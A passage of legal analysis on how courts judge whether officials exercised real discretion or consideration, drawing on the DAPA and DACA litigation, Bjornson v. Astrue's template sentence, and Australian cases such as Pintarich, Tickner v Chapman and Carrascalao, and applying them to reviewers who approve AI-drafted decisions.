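The states objected that officials would not consider refusing anyone within the policy, whereas Jeanell Hippolyte had objected that officials would not consider approving anyone outside it. Courts hear the states' kind of complaint less often because an applicant who receives a routine approval has no reason to sue. A template that makes approval automatic may therefore come before a court only if somebody else can show that the approvals harm them. Texas could show this because it expected to lose money on driving licences for the people approved.

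In February 2015, before DAPA opened, a federal trial judge in Texas halted it with a preliminary injunction, an order that holds matters in place until trial. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the injunction by two votes to one. In *State of Texas v. United States of America* (2015), Judge Smith asked whether DAPA imposed rights and obligations and whether it "genuinely" left officials free to exercise discretion. He accepted that the memorandum appeared to give them discretion. But the way an agency applies a document can also make it binding, and the only evidence of how the agency would apply DAPA came from an older programme.

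### The evidence from the older programme

Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) began in 2012 for people who had come to the United States before they were 16. The memorandum that created it also promised individual decisions, and Johnson had ordered a "similar" process for DAPA. By the end of 2014, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) had accepted about 723,000 DACA applications for evaluation and denied about 5% of them. When the trial judge asked how many of those applicants had met all the criteria and still been refused, the government gave no number. The judge concluded that there were none and that the promise of discretion was "merely pretext".

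The judge also relied on USCIS's paperwork for DACA. Nearly 150 pages of operating procedures specified the evidence applicants had to provide, the weight officers should give it and the standard of proof. Officers could not accept a sworn statement alone as proof of age or education. If they needed more evidence, they had to request it using a set of templates, which internal documents repeatedly described as mandatory, and allow 87 days for a reply. They recorded denials by ticking boxes on a standard form. The judge added that certain denials under DAPA would need a supervisor's approval, and that officers would have no option to grant DAPA to someone who failed any criterion.

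Two witnesses gave written declarations about what officers did. Kenneth Palinkas, president of the officers' union, said managers had taken steps to ensure that applications were "simply rubberstamped" if the applicants met the criteria. He objected in particular that USCIS sent the files to service centres, where officers did not interview anyone, instead of to local field offices. Donald Neufeld, who ran the service centres, described a case-by-case process in which officers weighed evidence, made inquiries and could refer an applicant to a field office for interview. Officers had asked for more evidence nearly 200,000 times. Neufeld also gave examples of people refused as a matter of discretion, including suspected gang members and people with a series of arrests but no convictions.

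Smith agreed with the trial judge that these examples did not help the government. DACA's criteria excluded anyone who posed a threat to public safety, so an officer who refused a suspected gang member was applying the criteria rather than departing from them. The government also did not know how many of the 200,000 requests concerned anything other than the criteria.

Smith acknowledged weaknesses in the comparison between the programmes. People who expected a refusal would seem unlikely to apply for DACA. Its applicants were also younger than DAPA's would be, and so less likely to have something in their past that justified a refusal. DAPA also had extra discretionary criteria. Smith still upheld the trial judge's finding because he saw no clear error in it. The decision is therefore weaker authority than it may appear. The Fifth Circuit decided that a trial judge could reasonably have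 thought the states likely to prove that DAPA officers would lack discretion, without finding for itself that DACA officers lacked it. The court also upheld the injunction on a separate ground, that DAPA conflicted with the immigration statutes.

### Judge King's objections

Judge King, dissenting in *State of Texas v. USA*, thought the finding of pretext was clearly wrong. The trial judge had made it before DAPA started and without a hearing to test the conflicting declarations. She also thought he had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The states were asking for the injunction, so they had to show that officers had no discretion. But they, like the government, had produced no count of discretionary refusals, and the judge had accepted their assertion that there were none because the government could not disprove it.

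The government explained that the number was missing because, until shortly before the case, USCIS had no automatic way to sort denials by reason. King did not think an agency had to collect statistics for the convenience of a future opponent. Smith answered that the parties had had two months, more than 80 exhibits and a specific request from the judge. Both have a point, but USCIS could have sampled the denials instead of counting them all. It had denied 38,080 applications, and its staff could have read a random 400. If only one denial in a hundred had been discretionary, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been about 2%. An agency that holds the files and will not look at even a few hundred of them can fairly expect a court to draw an inference against it, though it has less reason to expect this if nobody asked it to look.

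King also argued that a low denial rate was unsurprising, because applicants paid a substantial fee and gave their names and addresses to the department that could deport them, so few would apply unless they were confident of approval. Smith thought that a government promise not to pursue people it turned down had reduced this risk. King replied that the website cited for that promise did not contain it. Her argument is persuasive even if the website did contain the promise, since a person with a doubtful past would have to trust it enough to risk deportation.

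The trial judge also listed the most common reasons for rejecting applications as reasons for denying them. USCIS "rejects" an application at the outset for a defect such as a missing signature or fee, and "denies" one after an officer has considered it. The mistake made the officers' decisions look more mechanical than they were. Smith conceded it but did not think it affected the result.

King wrote that the test is whether officials make decisions mechanically, and a standard form shows only how they record them. An officer can think for an hour about whether somebody is dangerous and then tick a box. She was not persuaded by the length of the procedures either, because every policy channels discretion to some degree, and detailed instructions may still leave room for an individual decision. She feared that if agencies had to consult the public on every such policy, they would stop writing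 their policies down, and enforcement would become more arbitrary. The trial judge had also quoted President Obama's warning that officials who did not follow the policy would face consequences. King pointed out that the policy required them to decide case by case, so they had to use their discretion to follow it.

The hardest disagreement was over what counts as discretion. In King's view, an officer who decides whether an applicant threatens public safety is already exercising it, because nobody can apply that criterion mechanically. Covilla made a similar point about inspectors deciding whether fruit is "rotten". King is right that this takes judgment, but the judgment is about whether a criterion applies. The memorandum also promised that officers could refuse someone who met every specific criterion. Evidence that officers thought hard about public safety makes "rubberstamped" an unfair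 description of their work, but it does not show that they would ever have considered such a refusal.

### How the finding fared later

The Supreme Court took the case, but Justice Antonin Scalia's death left it with only eight members. In 2016 it divided equally and affirmed the Fifth Circuit's judgment in a single sentence. The injunction stayed in place, but the Court did not decide whether approval rates can prove a lack of discretion. The Trump administration withdrew DAPA in 2017, and the parties then dismissed the case without a trial.

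In 2018 several of the states returned to the same trial judge, Judge Hanen, to challenge DACA itself. He had far more evidence in this case, *Texas v. United States*, but found it "equivocal". Some of it supported the states. The USCIS service centre in Texas had never turned down anyone who met the criteria. In 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, had confirmed that USCIS could not identify anyone who appeared to meet them and was refused purely as a matter of discretion, though she did so in the memorandum that ended the programme. Other evidence pointed towards discretion. Denials had risen since the 2015 injunction, and a USCIS instructor had written in an email that she jokingly described the standard as whether "you would want to live next door to the person". Hanen thought the department might have given officers more discretion because of his earlier ruling,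 but he could not tell. This time he held the states to their burden of proof and found that they had not clearly shown an absence of discretion.

He still thought the states were likely to win, because DACA so plainly conferred rights and imposed obligations. But he refused an injunction because they had waited nearly six years to sue. In discussing what officers might be doing, he quoted an older decision, *Pickus v. U.S. Board of Parole* (1974), which describes something very close to narrowing. The Parole Board had listed factors for its members to consider when deciding whether to release a prisoner. The list gave no formula and left members free to consider other things. The judges nevertheless thought it would narrow the decision-maker's "field of vision" and encourage reliance on the listed factors at the expense of others. They held that the Board should have consulted the public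 before adopting it. American courts can therefore object to guidance that steers officials' attention, without proof that anyone felt bound by it. But the objection is to how the agency adopted the guidance, so a prisoner who wanted the Board to consider an unlisted factor would need a different argument.

The Fifth Circuit (2022) relied less on approval rates when it ruled on DACA. It noted the conflicting evidence, assumed in the government's favour that officers could refuse people who met the criteria, and still held that DACA was a substantive rule. "The mere existence of some discretion" was not enough to make DACA a policy statement, because the memorandum had created a streamlined process for giving important, predefined benefits to more than 800,000 people.

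The department had meanwhile issued the programme as a formal rule after notice and comment, in the same form as the 2012 memorandum. Judge Smith (2025), in *State of Texas v. United States of America*, treated this as curing the procedural defect, although the court largely upheld the trial judge's ruling that the programme conflicted with the immigration statutes. The cure did not depend on giving officers more freedom, which an English court would ask for if it found a fetter.

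### What approval rates can prove

In the 2015 decision, the court inferred from outcomes and paperwork that officials were not making a choice. Courts in other countries can use the same method to find fettering when, unlike in Hippolyte's case, the authority has not put its error in writing. But the DACA figures alone could not support the inference.

A denial rate of 5% is compatible with either side's account. If 5% of applicants fail the criteria and officers approve everyone else, nobody has used discretion to refuse. If 1% fail the criteria and officers refuse another 4% because of something else in their past, the denial rate is the same, but officers have used their discretion nearly 29,000 times in 723,000 cases. The useful figure is the number of people who met the criteria but were refused, so the trial judge was right to ask for it. For a policy of refusal such as the one in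 Hippolyte's case, it would be the number who failed the criteria but succeeded.

As with the councils' appeals, even a reliable count of zero means little unless some of the cases called for a different result. That condition is easy to meet in a programme as large as DACA. By the end of 2014 USCIS had approved about 636,000 applications. If one in 10,000 of those applicants had a problem that the criteria did not list but that was serious enough to justify refusal, officers would have approved about 64 of them, which would be hard to explain if they felt free to refuse. But self-selection could make such cases much rarer than that. The best evidence would be in the files. A few cases in which the officer did not discuss such a problem would prove more than the overall approval rate.

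The records must also be able to show a departure if there was one. USCIS did not name a discretionary refusal in 2015, but this was weak evidence because it could not then sort its denials by reason. Duke's admission two years later was somewhat stronger evidence, although she was ending the programme and had no reason to search hard for evidence in its favour. Figures from after a lawsuit need similar care, since an authority may change its practice because it has been sued.

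Forms and procedures can fill some of these gaps, but only if they bear on the choice in dispute. The mandatory templates for requesting evidence tied officers to set wording and a set deadline, which is little evidence of whether they could refuse an applicant once the evidence arrived. A denial form that lists every permitted reason and has no space for another is more informative, because an officer who wants to refuse on an unlisted ground has nowhere to record it. A form or screen with no option to approve someone who failed a criterion is stronger evidence still, at least on whether officers could make an exception in the applicant's favour. A court can establish such a restriction by looking at the form or screen, without knowing how many applications officials approved.

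## Bjornson v. Astrue: a template that reversed the order of reasoning

A form restricts an official if it has no box for a particular outcome, but a template can distort a decision even when it leaves every outcome open. The US Social Security Administration gave such a template to the judges who decide disability claims. Its wording fit any finding about a claimant's ability to work, but it implied that the judge had made that finding first and then used it to decide whether to believe the claimant.

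### How a disability judge reaches a decision

A person denied disability benefits can appeal to an administrative law judge, who works for the agency rather than the courts. The judge asks up to five questions in order. Is the claimant working? Do they have a severe impairment? Is the impairment on a list of conditions that count as disabling, or equivalent to one of them? If not, can they still do their old job? If they can't, can they do any other? Before the last two questions, the judge must assess the claimant's "residual functional capacity", the most they can still do despite their limitations. The judge might find that someone can sit for six hours of a working day and lift 10 pounds. An employment expert then testifies about whether there are jobs for a person with those limits.

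Medical tests often cannot show how much pain someone is in. The agency's rules therefore require the judge to consider the claimant's own account of the symptoms along with the medical evidence. The judge need not believe the whole account, but must decide how much of it to believe in order to work out what the claimant can do.

Staff writers draft most of these decisions on the judge's instructions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Office of Disability Adjudication and Review Decision-Writing Process* (2010), an audit of the agency's hearing offices. In January 2006 the agency gave every hearing office a library of more than 2,000 templates, which it hoped would reduce legal errors and poorly explained reasoning. The templates may have helped a little. The agency's internal appeal body sent back 24% of the cases it dealt with in 2005 and 22% in 2009, although the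 figure reached 27% in between and other reforms were under way. But when the auditors surveyed the judges on that body, five of the eleven who replied said the main weakness of template-based decisions was a lack of adequate reasons.

### "Meaningless boilerplate"

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, had complained about the same weakness earlier that year. In *Denise Parker v. Michael Astrue* (2010), Judge Richard Posner considered the claim of a woman with nearly constant pelvic pain, which a series of operations had failed to relieve. The administrative law judge found that she could stand and sit for six hours of a working day. In a stock sentence, the administrative law judge accepted that Parker's conditions could produce her symptoms but said that her statements about their "intensity, persistence and limiting effects" were "not entirely credible". Posner called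 this "meaningless boilerplate" because it didn't show how much weight her testimony had been given. The administrative law judge might have thought that Parker was exaggerating slightly or that she was faking.

Almost the same sentence appeared in two other cases the court heard that day. One concerned Nary Kheng, a Cambodian refugee who had survived torture as a child and suffered from nightmares and memory lapses. Her judge inserted the sentence but otherwise gave no sign of disbelieving her. He refused benefits on the ground that her psychiatric problems had "all surfaced" after her insurance cover ended, which contradicted his own statement that she already had them by then. The stock sentence may therefore have expressed a doubt he never had. The court reversed both refusals and sent the claims back to the agency.

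### Christine Bjornson's headaches

Two years later, in *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), Posner considered a version of the sentence with a new ending. It now dismissed the claimant's statements "to the extent they are inconsistent with the above" assessment of residual functional capacity.

Christine Bjornson had apparently undergone nine operations on her brain and spine. She testified that she had excruciating headaches four or five days a week, and that the painkillers sent her back to bed for hours. Dr Muhammad Rafiq, hired by a state agency to examine her, thought that in an eight-hour day she could sit for 90 minutes, stand for an hour and walk for half an hour, and would have to lie down for the rest. The employment expert said that Bjornson could work as a clerk in an estate agent's office if she could sit or stand as she wished, but that there were no jobs she could do if she also had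 to lie down for at least an hour a day at irregular times. So the outcome depended heavily on whether the administrative law judge believed her. He decided that she was exaggerating and could do sedentary work.

A simplified example shows what is wrong with the sentence. Suppose a claimant's medical records alone suggest she can sit for six hours a day, but she says pain limits her to two. The judge should first decide how far to believe her. Her capacity is two hours if the judge believes her entirely, and it might be four or six if the judge thinks she is exaggerating. A judge who took the sentence literally would instead start with a capacity of six hours, disbelieve her account because it is inconsistent with that figure, and leave her capacity at six. She would lose even if her account were true, because the judge rejected it for conflicting with a finding made without considering it.

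The judge may have weighed her account properly before settling on six hours. If so, the sentence is circular rather than unfair, because it tests her account against a conclusion that already reflected the judge's disbelief of parts of it. Either way, it does not explain why the judge disbelieved her.

Posner wrote that the sentence "gets things backwards". He also thought it was hard to reconcile with the agency's ruling at the time, which barred judges from disregarding a claimant's statements about pain solely because objective medical evidence did not confirm them. The word "above" was also wrong, because the assessment came later in the decision and only its conclusion had appeared so far.

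The government's brief called the sentence a "template", a passage the agency had drafted for its judges to insert wherever it applied. The government defended it as an indispensable aid to overworked judges. But when the court asked the government's lawyer what the sentence meant, he admitted he did not know. Posner advised the agency to closely examine the "utility and intelligibility" of its templates.

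The decision had other faults. The administrative law judge took a drop in Bjornson's complaints to her doctor as a sign that her headaches had improved, overlooking her testimony that she had concluded doctors could do nothing more for her. He suggested that Rafiq might have slanted his opinion out of sympathy for a patient, although Rafiq was not her doctor. He gave decisive weight to a doctor who had never examined her. He also treated her shopping and driving as evidence that she could hold a job, although she could do those things on her good days and with her family's help. Posner concluded that the administrative law judge had failed to "build a bridge" from the evidence to the finding that she could work full time. The court reversed the refusal of benefits and returned the case to the agency without awarding them.

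These other faults weaken *Bjornson* as evidence about templates. Posner said that the administrative law judge had based his finding about the claimant's capacity on his view that she was exaggerating. If so, the judge had reasoned in roughly the right order, though badly, and the template misdescribed his reasoning. The case establishes that the template described an unlawful way of reasoning, but not that any judge followed it.

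### When the sentence does no harm

Later that year the Seventh Circuit confirmed that the sentence alone would not invalidate a decision. The same wording had appeared in the decision refusing benefits to Robert Filus, a former truck driver with back pain. In *Robert Filus v. Michael Astrue* (2012), Judge Diane Wood, who had sat with Posner in *Bjornson*, said that the wording reversed the proper order of reasoning by "forcing the testimony into a foregone conclusion". But she held that it can be harmless if the administrative law judge has otherwise explained the conclusion adequately. The administrative law judge had pointed out that Filus did housework every day without taking pain medication, and Wood upheld the refusal.

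Other decisions follow the same pattern. In 2014, the court set aside a refusal containing the *Bjornson* sentence because the evidence did not support the finding that the claimant's complaints of pain were not credible (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2014). In *Laborin v. Berryhill* (2017), Judge Ronald Gould of the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that judges should not use the sentence, because they must consider a claimant's testimony when determining capacity and so cannot discredit it for conflicting with the capacity they find. But he too accepted that the sentence could be harmless. Laborin won because his judge had not given clear and convincing reasons for rejecting his account of his pain.

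Published opinions probably exaggerate how often claimants win such cases. Barry Schultz, whose law office represented Bjornson, said in the ABA Journal's *Posner opinion takes aim at denial of disability benefits* that most of the Seventh Circuit's reversals in this field are published and most of its affirmances are not.

The court has sometimes gone further and excused gaps in the reasons themselves. In *Randy Schomas v. Michael Astrue* (2013), the administrative law judge did not explain why he preferred one of three assessments of what Schomas could do. The Seventh Circuit upheld the refusal because it could predict "with great confidence" that a new hearing would end the same way. In *Filus*, by contrast, the error was harmless because the reasons were already in the decision. *Schomas* is closer to the prediction that the English High Court made in Jeanell Hippolyte's case and the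 Court of Appeal rejected.

In *Best v. Berryhill* (2018), Alan Best argued that *Bjornson*'s criticism of a template sentence also applied to the layout of a whole decision. The judge who heard his claim had stated what work he could do before discussing the evidence about his diabetes and mental health, and Best argued that this was the same "backward" analysis. The Seventh Circuit disagreed. It found that the judge had merely stated her conclusion before some of the evidence that explained it, as written legal decisions often do, and that Best was making too much of where one paragraph came in a 19-page decision.

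That is surely right about a decision whose author has already thought the case through. People often work out an answer and then put it first to help the reader. But a reviewer who receives a complete AI draft reads it before adopting it as their own. If the draft opens with "the claimant can do sedentary work", the reviewer reads that conclusion before weighing the claimant's account, and may then check the account for consistency with the conclusion. The layout that was harmless in Best's case could therefore produce the order of reasoning that Posner criticised.

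### A new sentence

In March 2016 the Social Security Administration replaced its ruling on assessing claimants' credibility with *SSR 16-3p* (2016). LSNC's *Social Security evaluation of symptoms in disability cases*, a legal services summary, explains that the new ruling removed the word "credibility" from the agency's policy. By 2021 judges were using a sentence that described a claimant's statements as "not entirely consistent" with the medical and other evidence "for the reasons explained in this decision". The new sentence no longer compares the statements with the finding on capacity, so it avoids the logical mistake. It is unclear whether Posner's criticism prompted the change in wording.

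The new sentence refers to reasons that somebody still has to supply. In Vicki Wade's case, the Ninth Circuit (2021) reversed a refusal that used it, because the judge appeared to have discounted part of her testimony without giving specific reasons. Another claimant, in Justia's *Toma v. Saul*, objected that "not entirely consistent" suggested a judge would accept only an account that matched the record completely, which is a stricter test than the law allows. The court agreed that such phrases can be problematic, so rewording a template to remove one misleading implication can introduce another.

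### Structure, reasons and discretion

None of these courts called the problem fettering, and strictly it was not, because the administrative law judges had no discretion over outcomes to give up. A judge has to use judgment in weighing evidence, but must award benefits to a person who qualifies and refuse them to one who does not. The courts relied instead on the judge's duty to explain the decision and on a rule that the agency's lawyers may not defend it in court on grounds the agency did not adopt.

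The same structure could do more damage to a discretionary decision. A draft refusal for Hippolyte might begin by finding no exceptional circumstances, then give her family ties little weight because they were "inconsistent with the above finding". The reviewer might be willing to make an exception and still never count the ties towards one. An English court could call this a fetter, but it could also set the decision aside for failure to consider a relevant matter, without having to decide whether the reviewer was willing to make an exception.

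Some templates prevent writers from working in a different order. The Inspector General's auditors found one that did not let a writer continue without entering a date before the claimant's insurance ended. If the true date was later, the writer had to make one up and remember to correct it at the end. The writer therefore worked from a false premise for part of the process, although the template did not dictate whether the claimant won.

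Requiring reasons is a good remedy when their absence suggests that the decision-maker did not think about the case. This was often true with the old templates, because a judge or writer who inserted only the template sentence left an obvious gap. A language model can fill that gap with specific, plausible references to the file. A court that applied *Filus* to such a draft might well find the explanation adequate and any backward sentence harmless, even if the reviewer had weighed nothing. Winning on this ground also does not guarantee that the authority will reconsider the case afresh, because it may respond with a better explanation of the same refusal.

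The agency's rules for its human writers offer some protection against this reversal. Under the Social Security Administration's *Decision Writing Instructions*, updated in October 2026, the judge alone must analyse the evidence and make the findings, and cannot delegate this to a writer. The judge must give the writer instructions that state the outcome, the claimant's capacity, the supporting evidence and an evaluation of the claimant's account. If judges follow the rules, they decide before anyone drafts, and the instructions are a record that they did. An AI tool that drafts straight from the file produces the draft before the reviewer has decided. The reviewer's first recorded act may then be to approve the draft, which leaves a court little evidence of whether the reviewer weighed the claimant's account before reading the tool's conclusion.

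## Australian cases on template letters, summaries and time spent

In the American disability cases, the courts relied mainly on what the judge had written. In three Australian cases, the courts also looked at what an official had read and considered before a document went out in the government's name. The evidence included diaries, email times and testimony from an officer who had never read his own letter.

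### A letter its sender had not read

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. By November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. The tax office had discretion to waive the interest, for instance if special circumstances made that fair, and Pintarich's accountant asked it to waive all of it.

Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, received the request and discussed it with Pintarich by phone. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February 2015 it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank. According to Celantano's note of the call, Pintarich would pay the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest.

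Celantano then keyed some details into a "template bulk issue letter", one of hundreds of templates in use, and the system generated and sent the letter. The tax office agreed in the letter to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included an estimated amount of interest. The figure was about $17,000 more than the tax alone and over $300,000 less than the whole debt. Celantano had not read the letter and could not later explain why it included the sentence about interest. The bank lent Pintarich the money relying on the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office then told him that it was still considering the interest, and in May 2015 it demanded another $344,604.90. A year later it waived part of that amount.

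Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and could not decide the matter again. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with him that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they ruled against him because they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich until the end of January to pay, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest. He did not think he had the authority, because office policy limited officers at his level to waiving $75,000, although his legal authority had no limit.

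The two elements came from a case about a tribunal member who had signed a refugee decision that the tribunal had not yet sent out. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the dispute was about the outward act. Moshinsky and Derrington saw no reason not to apply the same test to an outward act with no conclusion behind it. They accepted that the result might seem unfair, and that people might become unsure whether they could rely on official letters. But they thought the situation "unlikely to arise very often", and added that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion.

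Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a decision usually follows a human mental process, but thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the necessary authority, was handling Pintarich's request, and meant to send a letter about it. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with different contents and signs it without checking, and who could not disown it afterwards. Kerr also pointed out that the tax office stood by what the letter said about payment dates but disowned what it said about interest, and that the bank might have lent money it would not otherwise have lent.

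Kerr's comparison is persuasive about who should bear the cost of the mistake, since only the tax office could have prevented it. But if every generated letter counted as a decision, a software fault could give away public money without any official choosing to. The law can address both concerns. Kerr noted that an authority can sometimes treat a decision as invalid because of a serious mistake and make it again, but the tax office chose not to argue this. The court asked whether Pintarich wanted to rely on contract or on estoppel, which can stop someone going back on a statement that another person has acted on. He did, but the judges held that it was too late, because the tax office might have run its case differently had he raised these points at trial. So *Pintarich* does not rule out holding an authority to an unread letter.

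*Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it had insufficient prospects of success. Tax professionals were unhappy with the outcome. A commentator for the Tax Institute (2018) found the question of whether there had been a decision intellectually engaging but of practically no help in running a modern tax system. The tax office later published its own account of what the case meant, and the law firm Sladen Legal called its views "troubling" in *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*. Accountants Daily reported the tax office's explanation that the system had not let the officer change the letter's text or its calculation of interest. This restriction makes the majority's prediction harder to accept, because the same mismatch could recur whenever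 an officer used this template for an arrangement it did not fit.

A reviewer can usually change every word of a letter drafted by an AI tool. But the wording may differ each time, so a reviewer who has read a hundred of the tool's letters still doesn't know what the next one contains.

### Four hundred representations and an adviser's assurance

In July 1994 Robert Tickner, the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned the building of a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years. A group of Ngarrindjeri women had objected to the bridge because of beliefs that they said men must not learn. Like Celantano, who had not read the letter he sent, Tickner had not read most of the material he had to consider before deciding. The Chapman family, who were developing a marina on the island, challenged the ban.

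The statute allowed the minister to impose a ban only after he had considered a report on the area and "any representations attached to the report". Professor Cheryl Saunders wrote the report and attached more than 400 representations from the public. They reached the minister's Canberra office on a Friday morning, when he was in Sydney. He made the ban the next day, because a temporary one was about to expire. He had read the report, and his office had faxed him two of the representations. For the others, he relied on an adviser who had not read them all herself but told him that the report reflected their contents.

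In the Federal Court of Australia's *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), all three judges held that the minister had not considered the representations. Chief Justice Black described considering a document as an "active intellectual process" directed at it. Justice Burchett said that the minister had to apply his own mind to the issues and could not simply rely on what others thought the representations were worth. Justice Kiefel, the strictest about summaries, held that a "mere summary" could not suffice because the minister would then be considering "someone else's view of them". The court also found that the public notice inviting representations had been too vague, which would have invalidated the ban anyway.

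The ruling on summaries depended heavily on the statute, which required the minister to consider both the report and the representations, so reading one could not count as considering the other. The statute also barred him from delegating the task, because a ban could override the serious interests of other people. The rule is looser where a statute does not single out documents that the minister must consider. In 1986 Chief Justice Gibbs of the High Court of Australia had accepted that a minister could rely on officials' summary, provided it left out no significant material fact. The UK's Government Legal Department now repeats that condition to civil servants.

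Even under the stricter statute, staff could help the minister. Black said they could sort the representations into categories, group letters in common form, check that technical documents were what they purported to be, and summarise supporting material such as legal and financial papers. He thought some representations might also be suitable for summary, but the minister would have to look at others himself, including those that made their point with photographs.

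Software could do much of the work on Black's list, such as grouping 150 copies of the same campaign letter. It would be riskier to let a tool report that the remaining letters "raise no new issues". That is close to what Tickner's adviser told him, and a minister who accepts it has considered the tool's assessment rather than the letters themselves.

*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) applies *Tickner* to language models and argues that officials cannot delegate the duty to think about a case to software, just as they cannot delegate it to an assistant. Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every page, but says the minister should personally consider the core arguments that might decide the case. He also quotes the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, who suggests that relying too heavily on technology could be challenged in Britain and Australia as a fetter on discretion.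 *Tickner* gives this only limited support, because most officials who use drafting tools have no personal duty to consider particular documents.

### Forty-three minutes

At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, the Federal Court set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel two men's visas and ordered their immediate release from detention. The men were Mr Carrascalao, who had arrived from East Timor aged seven and lived in Australia for 41 years, and Mr Taulahi, a Tongan citizen who had come at 12. The minister had cancelled their visas because of their links to motorcycle gangs and, in Carrascalao's case, his criminal record. The department had expected to lose and had been preparing for the minister to cancel the visas again before it had to release the men.

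Officials emailed the new papers, about 370 pages on Carrascalao and 330 on Taulahi, to the minister's Brisbane office at 7:37 and 7:43 pm. At 7:49 a member of the minister's staff texted the department, "I should have it sorted in 40 min". The minister cancelled Taulahi's visa at 8:18 and Carrascalao's at 8:25, while both men were still in detention. In each case he signed the department's draft statement of reasons without changing it.

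In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia calculated that the Minister had at most 43 minutes to consider both cases, after allowing five minutes for his staff to print and collate the first set of papers. If he finished Taulahi's case before returning to Carrascalao's, he had at most 30 minutes for one and 13 for the other. The judges held that this was not enough time for the active intellectual process described in *Tickner*, and set aside both visa cancellations.

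The court did not require the minister to read all 700 pages, which would have meant reading about 16 pages a minute for 43 minutes. At a minimum, he had to read the department's two submissions and the two sets of draft reasons, then decide whether he needed to look at the attachments. Those four documents came to only 41 pages, which a quick reader could finish in the time, so the court's inference depended on how much thinking the decisions required as well as on reading speed. In the draft reasons, the minister repeatedly stated that he had "considered", "noted" or "accepted" some matter. The judges said these were not "mere verbal formulae" and that it would take him considerable time to form so many views. The consequences for the men and their families were severe, and the law gave the men no right to put their case before he decided.

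The judges stressed that they would not lightly make such a finding and that the men had to prove it with clear evidence. But neither the minister nor his chief of staff gave evidence about how he spent the 43 minutes, which allowed the judges to draw the inference more confidently. They accepted that he might have sincerely believed he had given the cases full consideration, but still found the decisions invalid because he had not had time to do so.

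The minister had conceded that he had to give each case "proper, genuine and realistic consideration". The court traced this phrase to a 1987 judgment about officials who apply a policy without regard to the merits. In that judgment, Justice Gummow added that officials must "be ready in a proper case to depart from any applicable policy". The phrase therefore began as part of the rule against fettering. The judges also warned that the phrase can tempt courts to review the merits of a decision, which may be why they relied so much on the time the minister spent.

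The department's papers are also relevant to templates, because the minister's decision form listed options for leaving the visas in place, but the only draft reasons he received were for cancelling them. The judges did not call this a fetter, but they inferred that the office had a policy of avoiding the release of people like these two men, and that the time pressure was in effect self-imposed.

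The court accepted summaries more readily than Kiefel had. Even a minister who must decide personally could use officials' summaries if they were accurate and sufficiently full. But if a summary was materially deficient, the court might infer that the minister had not considered the case properly. A summary might also be unsuitable for a substantive argument, rather than a factual claim, because it could lose some of the argument's force. If the summary directed the minister to the original documents, he had to take account of that. The court rejected a complaint that the minister had given only lip service to representations from Carrascalao's solicitor, which the department had summarised for him. Nobody had shown that the summary was inaccurate or incomplete. Donnelly (2018), in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, agreed that the minister had not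 actively engaged with the cases as a whole, but criticised other parts of the judgment.

The limit on summarising arguments matters most for AI tools. A tool may accurately summarise an applicant's three-page letter as "claims hardship on return" and still leave out everything that makes the claim convincing. The AI summaries that British officials use in asylum cases carry the same risk.

### What a log of reviewing times can prove

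An office that uses a drafting tool may have a log of when each reviewer opened and approved each draft. Suppose a reviewer approves 60 drafts in a seven-hour day, or one every seven minutes, and each file contains 12,000 words. At 240 words a minute, reading one file would take 50 minutes. The log is strong evidence that the reviewer did not read most of the files, but seven minutes is plenty of time to read a two-page draft. The lawfulness of the decisions then depends on whether the reviewer was entitled to rely on the draft's summary of the file, and whether that summary was good enough.

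A long logged time proves much less than a short one, since a draft can stay open while the reviewer does something else. Sometimes there is no log and the parties argue over estimates, as they did in the Canadian visa case *Mehrara*. An authority's own plans may then provide evidence. Pasquale describes a project in Nevada to use a language model for rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, aimed at cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee is supposed to check every recommendation. If the five minutes includes that check, a claimant could cite the target as evidence of how little time the referee had to think.

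### The same absence, with opposite results

Pintarich lost a waiver of more than $300,000 in interest because nobody at the tax office had considered whether to grant it. Carrascalao and Taulahi won their cases because the minister had not thought enough about their visas. An official's failure to think can therefore deprive a favourable letter of legal effect or invalidate an unfavourable decision.

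The cases can be reconciled because the minister knew he was cancelling two visas, and so had reached a conclusion, although without proper consideration, while Celantano did not know that his letter dealt with the interest at all. On that view, a reviewer who glances at an AI draft marked "grant" and approves it has made a decision, and the applicant can probably rely on it until someone successfully challenges it. But if the reviewer approves a letter about payment dates without noticing that the tool has added a sentence waiving the interest, the authority could argue, as the tax office did, that it never decided to waive anything. A language model can add such a sentence to any letter, so this may happen more often than the majority in *Pintarich* expected.

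The authority also controls most of the evidence. Celantano's testimony that he had not read the letter helped his employer, while the immigration minister gave no evidence. An authority has reason to prove that its official was inattentive when a letter is too generous, and to keep quiet about it when a letter is harsh. Courts could reduce this advantage by treating records the same way whichever side relies on them. If an authority can use a log showing a four-second approval to disown a grant, an applicant refused in four seconds should be able to use the log to challenge the refusal.

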